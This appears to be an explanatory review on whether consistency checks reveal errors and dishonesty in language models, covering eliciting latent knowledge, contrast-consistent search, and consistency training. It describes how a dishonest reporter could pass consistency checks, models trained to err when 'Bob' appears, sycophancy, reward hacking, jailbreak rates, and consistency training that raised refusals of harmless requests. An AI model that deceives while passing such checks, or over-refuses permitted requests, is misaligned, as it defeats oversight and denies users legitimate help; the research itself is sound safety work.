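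Nobody has established why models make self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark. If the benchmark's answer is wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answer will be marked wrong every time, and so will a larger one. Such mistakes would also keep the number of self-consistent errors flat while other errors disappear as models grow.

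Asking a different model may catch errors that rewording misses. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this to improve error detection by training a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. But the classifier had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so it can't be trained where nobody can mark them. Comparing two models' answers needs no marking, but it misses the error if both models learned the same falsehood.

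Another option is to ask about something that the false claim should imply. A model that always names Sydney as the capital may still say that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra. If it also says that the parliament meets in the capital, its three answers can't all be true. Rewording the original question would not have produced that contradiction. But the method works only if the model has learned where the parliament meets, because a model that also places the parliament in Sydney gives consistent answers.

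## What consistency shows about honesty and hidden beliefs

A model may answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned that in training, or it could give that answer while internally representing Canberra as the capital. Researchers often call a model *dishonest* in the second case, where its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it. Some hope that consistency checks can reveal dishonesty as well as ordinary errors.

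Inconsistency is easiest to interpret when a model's answers change with something irrelevant to the truth. Pres and colleagues describe a common test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers keep the question fixed, change only the user's stated opinion, and measure how far the answer moves towards it. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney to users who favor Sydney and Canberra to users who favor Canberra, it is probably not reporting a settled view to both. It might be treating each user's opinion as evidence, but that is a weak reason to change its answer about a capital city. A mismatch can therefore count against honesty. A model that names Sydney to everyone passes the test, but it is much harder to say whether its consistency is evidence of honesty.

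### The cost of keeping up a false story

One reason to think consistency is a sign of honesty is that liars have more to keep track of than honest people. Suppose a man spends Friday evening at a casino and tells his wife that he worked late. She asks what he ate, how he got home and whether he saw her cousin at the office. If he had worked late, he could answer from memory, but instead he has to invent each answer and make sure it fits the others. Any two answers might clash, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 1,225 for fifty.

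Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a version of this argument for AI systems. They imagine a system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after the system acts. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To forecast that footage accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering. The problem is how to train another part, the reporter, so that its output reveals the tampering to people.

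People can train the reporter only on cases where they know what happened, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* works out where the diamond is from the predictor's internal workings and reports that. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
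| The diamond stays in place | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it after faking the footage | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Consistency checks might distinguish the two, because a human simulator handles each case separately. If two thefts are nearly identical, but the thief's fake screen later rips on camera in only one, the human simulator reports tampering only in that one. A person who compares the two reports may wonder why.

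Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example in which some actions cause tampering in a way that people don't understand. The predictor gives these actions a 49% chance of leading to tampering and a 1% chance of leading to a successful defense of the diamond, while people would put both at 1%. The footage looks fine in either case, so it looks fine about half the time. Since people consider the two explanations equally likely, the human simulator divides that half evenly between them.

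| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if unrelated | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | Under 1% |

The human simulator hardly ever reports both tampering and a safe diamond, because either one alone is enough to explain the footage. Its probabilities obey the laws of probability and look suspicious only because a person can see no reason why the two should exclude each other, so this check relies on human judgment as well as coherence.

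To pass these consistency checks, a dishonest reporter would have to consider many other situations before answering about any one. Thirty yes-or-no details can produce more than a billion situations, and people could choose at random which ones to compare. Honest answers might then take less computation than dishonest ones. If so, training that favored fast reporters would favor honest ones.

### Why a dishonest reporter might still pass

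Christiano and colleagues doubt this will always work. They suspect that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest reporter could pass them all, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. When people have to choose between consistent stories, they usually rely on something else, such as which story is simpler. Kolodny's argument starts from the same fact, that consistent beliefs can all be false.

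Their other doubt is that, if the predictor is complicated enough, honest translation could take more work than simulating a human, even with the consistency checks. The man at the casino has to invent his story, but a guard deceived by the camera already has a false one. She believes that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody came in, and that the alarm stayed silent because there was nothing to set it off. These beliefs fit together because she has made sense of what she saw. A human simulator reports what she would believe, so much of its consistency takes no extra work. The extra work of passing the checks depends mainly on how complicated human beliefs are. The work of honest translation depends on the predictor, which might represent the room atom by atom and have nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

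Christiano and colleagues call this reply "very far from watertight" and think some check may yet give honesty a large advantage. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure against a method, however unlikely. Their reply is a good reason not to treat consistency as proof of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems would usually pass. If dishonest systems pass less often than honest ones, a pass is still evidence of honesty.

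The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that followed, which drew 197 proposals for getting such a system to report what it knows. Some used consistency to stop a reporter from making up answers where people are unsure. The Center replied that consistency can't settle questions unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. People can leave out such remote questions, but when tampering is possible, the evidence also leaves open many questions that matter, including whether tampering took place.

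### Searching a model's internal activity

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for consistency inside models instead of in their answers. A model that outputs a falsehood may still represent the truth internally, and they thought that few other features would share truth's logical structure. In particular, a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has six steps:

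1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal activity for each as a list of numbers.
3. From each list, subtract the average for all versions that end in the same word. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from ending in "Yes" or "No".
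4. Build a *probe*, a simple formula that turns each list into a probability that the version is true. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Adjust the weights to minimize the loss given below, without using any correct answers or changing the model.
6. To answer a question, average the probability of "Yes" with 1 minus the probability of "No", and see whether the result is above one half.

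If $p^+$ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its probability for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes incoherence and equals four times the gain in Brier score that moving to the projection would guarantee. With this term alone, a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have zero loss, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which rewards confidence.

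| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Incoherence term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The loss is the same for a confident "yes" as for a confident "no", so we can't use it to tell which of the probe's two groups of questions has the answer "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the more accurate labeling, which requires knowing some of the answers, but they also outline a way to choose without knowing any.

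"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two options. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, so contrast-consistent search had missed a good deal of the information in the models' internal activity.

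Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference suggests that UnifiedQA represented the truth while outputting falsehoods, but models behaved much the same when the earlier answers were correct, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the added text was unusual. Burns and colleagues did not test their method on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

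### Features that satisfy the same constraint

The method depends on truth being one of the few features with the right structure, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. For example, suppose a probe detects only whether a question contains the letter q. It gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question contains a q, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

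They also proved that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The table above suggests why. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 reverses the answer to a question but leaves the loss at 0.01, and one can make the swap for some questions and not others.

These proofs show that bad probes exist, but not that a search will find them. A probe this simple may be unable to pick out the letter q from a model's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each question. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

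A more realistic experiment added the opinion of Alice, a character described in the text as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the question.

That explanation doesn't fit a third experiment, in which the text never gave Alice's answer to the question. It gave examples of her classifying texts by topic, and it said that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. When the next text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. They did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed at the task. Two search methods that ignore consistency were more accurate about companies.

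A probe that reports Alice's view has the same fault as a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency constraints, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs will satisfy the constraints too. This is a conjecture, and it may be too pessimistic about demanding checks, since real people often contradict themselves and would fail them. But a model could also represent an imaginary person whose beliefs are perfectly consistent and wrong. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth.

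Consistency may not even explain the successes of contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues also tried dropping their loss and using the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions differed most. This was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the full method. Most of the accuracy apparently came from comparing two versions of each question, which picks out truth if the versions differ more in truth than in anything else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge either.

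Models can nevertheless represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes still recovered the correct answers from the models' internal activity, even on harder problems than those used to train the probes. The best method compared "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, as Burns and colleagues had, but it learned from correct answers instead of relying on consistency. It is therefore most useful when people can check answers to easy questions and want answers to harder ones.

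### Choosing answers that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) presents a newer method that uses the relations between a model's answers to produce training data. In the version for large datasets, a model first answers a set of questions, and the program repairs any contradictions among the answers. The program then divides the questions into groups, keeping logically related ones together. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the answers to all the other groups, has the copy answer the group again, and repairs any new contradictions. After several rounds, each answer should be one that the model would predict from the rest.

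Wen and colleagues call this "internal coherence", but it has little to do with the probability laws. It is closer to the mutual support that Olsson discussed, and his doubts about whether mutual support leads to truth apply here too.

In practice, though, the method seems to work well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others have matched the accuracy of models trained on correct answers. It explains that they all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the original model gives the highest joint probability. This is also the set with the shortest description if likelier sets get shorter codes, with about $-\log_2 P$ bits for a set of probability $P$.

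An invented example shows what this can and can't do. Suppose that a model answers four questions about whether breaking a mirror, walking under a ladder, opening an umbrella indoors and meeting a black cat bring bad luck. There are 16 possible sets of answers. The model has learned from text by skeptics and by superstitious people, so it gives these probabilities:

| Set of answers | Probability | Length in bits |
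|---|---|---|
| "No" to all four | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| "Yes" to all four | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Each of the 14 mixtures | 0.036 | 4.8 |

The method picks the skeptic's answers and rejects every mix of skeptical and superstitious ones, so it would correct a model that got one of the four wrong. But the superstitious answers also predict each other, and they rank second only because more of the model's training text came from skeptics. If more of it had come from superstitious people, the method would have picked four false answers.

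So the method's accuracy comes from what the model learned before the procedure began. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* similarly describes the whole process, including the original training, as only partly unsupervised. The results it cites are about accuracy rather than honesty. If a model tends to say what people would believe, those answers may well be the easiest to predict from one another.

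### Whether a model has beliefs to report

All these methods assume that a model has something like beliefs, which its answers may or may not express. The coherence test that Andrews and Sarkar used doesn't need this assumption, because it applies only to responses. The dominance theorem doesn't need it either, since projecting incoherent probabilities onto the set of coherent ones improves the Brier score whether or not anyone believes them. Inferring honesty does need it, because the model must have some view that its answers could misreport.

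Christiano and colleagues think it may become less and less clear whether advanced models are explaining their own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say. If a model is only predicting, its consistency may be better evidence about the person than about the model. Its false answers could still mislead people, but it would be odd to call them lies.

They offer no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together would strongly suggest that a model knows something it isn't saying. The main ones are:

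- The question is unambiguous and concerns something in the outside world, such as where the diamond is.
- The model would answer correctly in cases where people could find out the answer, if doing so helped it in training.
- Some feature of the model's internal computation reliably varies with the fact in question.
- The model does its task better because of that correlation.

Consistency between answers is not one of the four conditions. That seems right, because a program that reads out a novelist's notes about an imaginary country can give consistent answers without having any information about the real world. A model could also meet all four conditions and still give contradictory answers in different conversations.

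The list suggests looking at what a model does as well as what it says. Suppose a travel assistant tells everyone that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but books a flight to Canberra whenever a diplomat needs to visit the capital. Suppose researchers also find an internal feature that guides these bookings, and changing it sends the diplomats to Sydney. They would then have good reason to say the assistant knows that Canberra is the capital, even if it always tells people otherwise.

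## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Developers can train a model to stop contradicting itself, often without knowing the right answers. But a model that tells some users that Australia's capital is Canberra and others that it is Sydney can also become consistent by telling everyone that it is Sydney.

### Scoring answers together

Pres and colleagues want training to score sets of related answers as well as single ones. They use a function, $\phi$, that takes several questions and the model's answers. In its simplest form, $\phi$ is 0 if the answers are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. In the sycophancy test described earlier, the answers should have the same meaning whatever opinion the user expresses.

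Their second case is factual consistency. A model that learns that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should also reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. They write this as a rule that contradictory statements must get opposite verdicts. That rule is too strong, because two statements can contradict each other and both be false, as with "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia". A developer should penalize a model only for accepting both.

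A reward for agreement alone can make a model worse. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability $p$ and "Sydney" otherwise, whatever the user's opinion. Two of its answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.58 if $p$ is 0.7 and 0.52 if $p$ is 0.4. It is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and rises as $p$ moves towards 0 or 1, so training pushes each model towards always giving the answer it already gave most often, which is Canberra for the first model and Sydney for the second.

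Pres and colleagues therefore combine the reward with an ordinary training objective, $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The first term might reward correct answers, or it might only keep the model close to its original behavior. Either can stop the model from withholding definite answers to avoid contradictions. But if the original model leaned towards Sydney, the first term will favor Canberra only if it depends on which answer is correct.

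One objection is that this moves the difficulty into defining $\phi$. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers fit together is usually easier than writing a correct one. They concede that consistency may make models somewhat worse at tasks that call for flexibility, and say that nobody yet knows how much. They also consider the worry that a model might become consistently deceptive, perhaps by forming a stable picture of itself and recognizing when people are testing it. They think deception gets harder to sustain as the number of checks grows. This is the argument that a false story is hard to keep up, and it faces the same doubts here.

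Rules like these cover only the conflicts that somebody thought to include. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalties that catch every conflict within a given set of answers. Like the rules, they don't require knowing the correct answers. For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit.

Andrews extends the idea to choices. Suppose a model has $8 to spend. It buys four apples when apples cost $2 and pears $1, and four pears when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought four of the other fruit for $4. If the model prefers more fruit to less, no stable preference explains both purchases, and economists can measure how far a set of choices is from having such an explanation. A further penalty checks whether one set of beliefs and preferences could explain a model's investments.

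Andrews stresses that a model could pass all these tests with terrible beliefs and aims. He also suggests testing a model within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree.

### One claim in two styles

More text and larger models may not remove incoherence, because predicting text well can require it. Dragonevskiy (2026) shows this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* with two imaginary writers who each wrote half of a model's training text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Suppose the first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. By Bayes' rule, a formal passage has an 80% chance of being by the first writer. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim probability 0.8 in a formal passage and 0.2 in an informal one.

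Within each style, the model's probabilities for the claim and its denial are coherent. But a bookmaker who buys a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true at the informal price, and sells the same ticket at the formal price, makes $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More training text of the same kind would only make the model's two probabilities for the claim more exact.

Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who is writing, so a model is right to use it when predicting text. But he points out that a user who asks a question formally gives the model no evidence about the answer, so the model is wrong to use style when answering questions. His result concerns models trained only to predict text, so it doesn't show that the problem remains after later training. Fixing the problem also doesn't establish who is right. Averaging 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.5, which is just the share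 of the text written by the author who asserts the claim.

### Training against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy also trained models to avoid Dutch books. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and his paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint. He set criteria for success before each experiment, but he recorded them in his own files rather than with an outside registry.

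He had planned to abandon the project at its first step if the median arbitrage profit against four small models was below 0.05, and it was below 0.025 for all four. When he looked at the data again, he found larger conflicts between the models' answers to Russian yes-or-no questions and their answers to English true-or-false questions about the same claims. He set new criteria and continued.

In the first experiment, he trained one group of copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B only to judge facts correctly. A second group had the same training plus a penalty equal to a bookmaker's guaranteed profit. For a statement and its negation, with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the penalty is $|p + p' - 1|/2$. For one statement in two formats, it is half the difference between the two probabilities. A second experiment added a Brier loss on the statements in the bets that were known to be true or false.

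| | First control | Bookmaker | Second control | Bookmaker and Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.862 | 0.789 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.940 | 0.914 |

A profit of 0.331 means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to a total about 0.66 away from 1, for example if the model gives 0.83 to both. The profit was 0.237 for the untrained model, so training on facts alone had made the incoherence worse, while the bookmaker almost eliminated it.

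But only some of the four runs with the bookmaker stayed accurate. One matched the control on facts and on chains of comparisons, while two did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one where the model gave 0.5 to everything and one where it gave extreme probabilities that bore little relation to the truth. Both avoid the penalty completely because the probabilities are coherent. These runs had also trained on correct answers to other questions, so including a loss tied to the truth in training was not enough to prevent collapse.

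With the Brier loss, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. Average accuracy on new facts was 0.848, compared with 0.832 for the control, a difference well within the variation between runs. The model became more coherent with no clear loss of accuracy, but there is little sign that coherence made it more accurate. The second experiment also used a weaker penalty and kept the best version saved during each run. The weaker penalty wasn't essential, because four runs at the original strength did about as well, but keeping the best version may have helped.

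Dragonevskiy later removed the bookmaker and kept the Brier loss. The median profit on negations still fell from 0.282 to 0.118, because a model that learns the truth of both a statement and its negation becomes coherent about them as a by-product. Profit between formats didn't fall, so the improvement there came from the bookmaker.

Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. Profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero. Profit between formats roughly halved, which just missed the target. One of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four later runs with adjusted settings all stayed accurate, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that the new settings reliably prevent the problem. A different small model, Phi-3.5, gave results much like those of the second experiment.

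### Projection without training

A developer can also make answers coherent without training, by replacing them with their projection. Dragonevskiy did this for the untrained small model on 206 pairs of statements. The share of correct answers rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on negation pairs but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on paraphrase pairs.

The fall is compatible with the dominance theorem. The theorem guarantees a better Brier score for each incoherent pair, but not more answers on the right side of 0.5, as the example of one statement in two wordings showed. When the two answers in a pair contradict each other, exactly one is right. Projection makes them agree, so afterwards both are right or both are wrong. The share of correct answers rises only if the answer further from 0.5 is usually the right one. That was apparently true for negations but not for paraphrases, although with so few pairs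 the small drop could be chance.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

Training against sycophancy usually has a more definite target than agreement, namely the model's own answer when the user expresses no opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used a method with three steps:

1. Ask the model a question plainly and record its reasoning and answer.
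2. Add a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct.
3. Train the model to give the recorded reply to the question with the suggestion.

They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on kinds of questions that weren't in this training. Before training, a user's suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. After training, the increase was only 3 points. For a control model trained on its own replies to plain questions, it was 16 points.

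The training also helped against eight other influences not included in it, such as a wrong example earlier in the prompt. Their average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. But the training hardly affected the model's tendency to switch its preference between two texts when their order changed. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as it did for the control.

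Irpan, Turner and colleagues repeated this with Google's models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They also tried training a model's internal activity, instead of its reply, to match what it would be without the user's opinion. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Matching replies | Matching internal activity |
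|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one test, matching replies cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

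Both methods assume that the model behaves well when asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues warn that the methods could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and filtered their training examples to prevent this.

### When the original behavior is bad

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They gave open models bad habits, producing 108 altered models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too.

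The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behavior, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice.

| Behavior | Matching replies | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
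| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Matching internal activity clearly increased sycophancy, which fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The increase from matching replies could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to their own models already being sycophantic, so that even the replies to plain prompts were often sycophantic. This can't fully explain the conflict, because the plain prompt in the paper's example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps some models had learned to reply with praise and confirmation whatever the question.

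Africa and Mani hypothesize more generally that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and weakens unstable ones, much as rewarding agreement strengthens a model's most common answer. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared the outputs of a small model and a large one, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show how much either model changes when someone rewords a prompt.

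As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely replies, without comparing or revising any replies. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. They conclude that training on a model's own output weakens the unstable habits, while selecting among replies strengthens sycophancy. But matching internal activity, which involves no selection, increased sycophancy the most, so the cause remains uncertain.

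Consistency training may be less risky for ordinary assistants. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but had almost no effect on versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani still advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to search for bad behavior again afterwards. They did not test deliberate deception, but they expect it to be a stable behavior that such training might strengthen.

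### Whether a check still works after training

A check loses much of its value once a model has been trained to pass it. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 760 right answers and 120 wrong ones passed, and the other 120 failed. Suppose training makes every answer pass without changing those that already did.

| | Share that pass | Share right among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 86% |
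| After, if all the failing answers end up right | 100% | 88% |
| After, if all the failing answers end up wrong | 100% | 76% |

Training a model to be consistent may make it more or less accurate, and a consistency check can't show which. The check also no longer helps anyone pick out doubtful answers, because although a contradiction would still prove an error, training has removed the contradictions. In Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, his bookmaker found little to exploit even though the models' probabilities were unrelated to the truth.

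One remedy is for the developer to keep some checks out of both training and the choice between trained versions. Dragonevskiy picked the best saved version of each model partly by its coherence on separate validation questions, so similar questions could no longer serve as an independent test.

A reworded version of the check used in training may be too similar to serve as a separate check. Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5 with a different Russian phrase for negation from the one used in training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control and less than 0.00001 for the training phrase. A developer who held back only the second phrase for testing would have found almost no inconsistency, whether or not the model's answers were true. By contrast, Chua and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist a user's suggestions did not make its answers to reworded questions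 more consistent, so rewording could still serve as a separate check on that model.

A held-out check should also be hard to pass by answering 50% to everything, so negation pairs alone are not enough. After training, developers still have to measure again how often right and wrong answers pass, using questions with known answers. If those questions are much easier than the ones nobody can answer, the measurement may not apply to the harder ones.

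Training models for accuracy and using consistency only to test them avoids part of this problem. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a forecasting model on how events turned out. The model became more coherent on checks designed by Paleka and colleagues. Its training had not rewarded coherence or used those checks, so it could not have improved just by learning to pass them.
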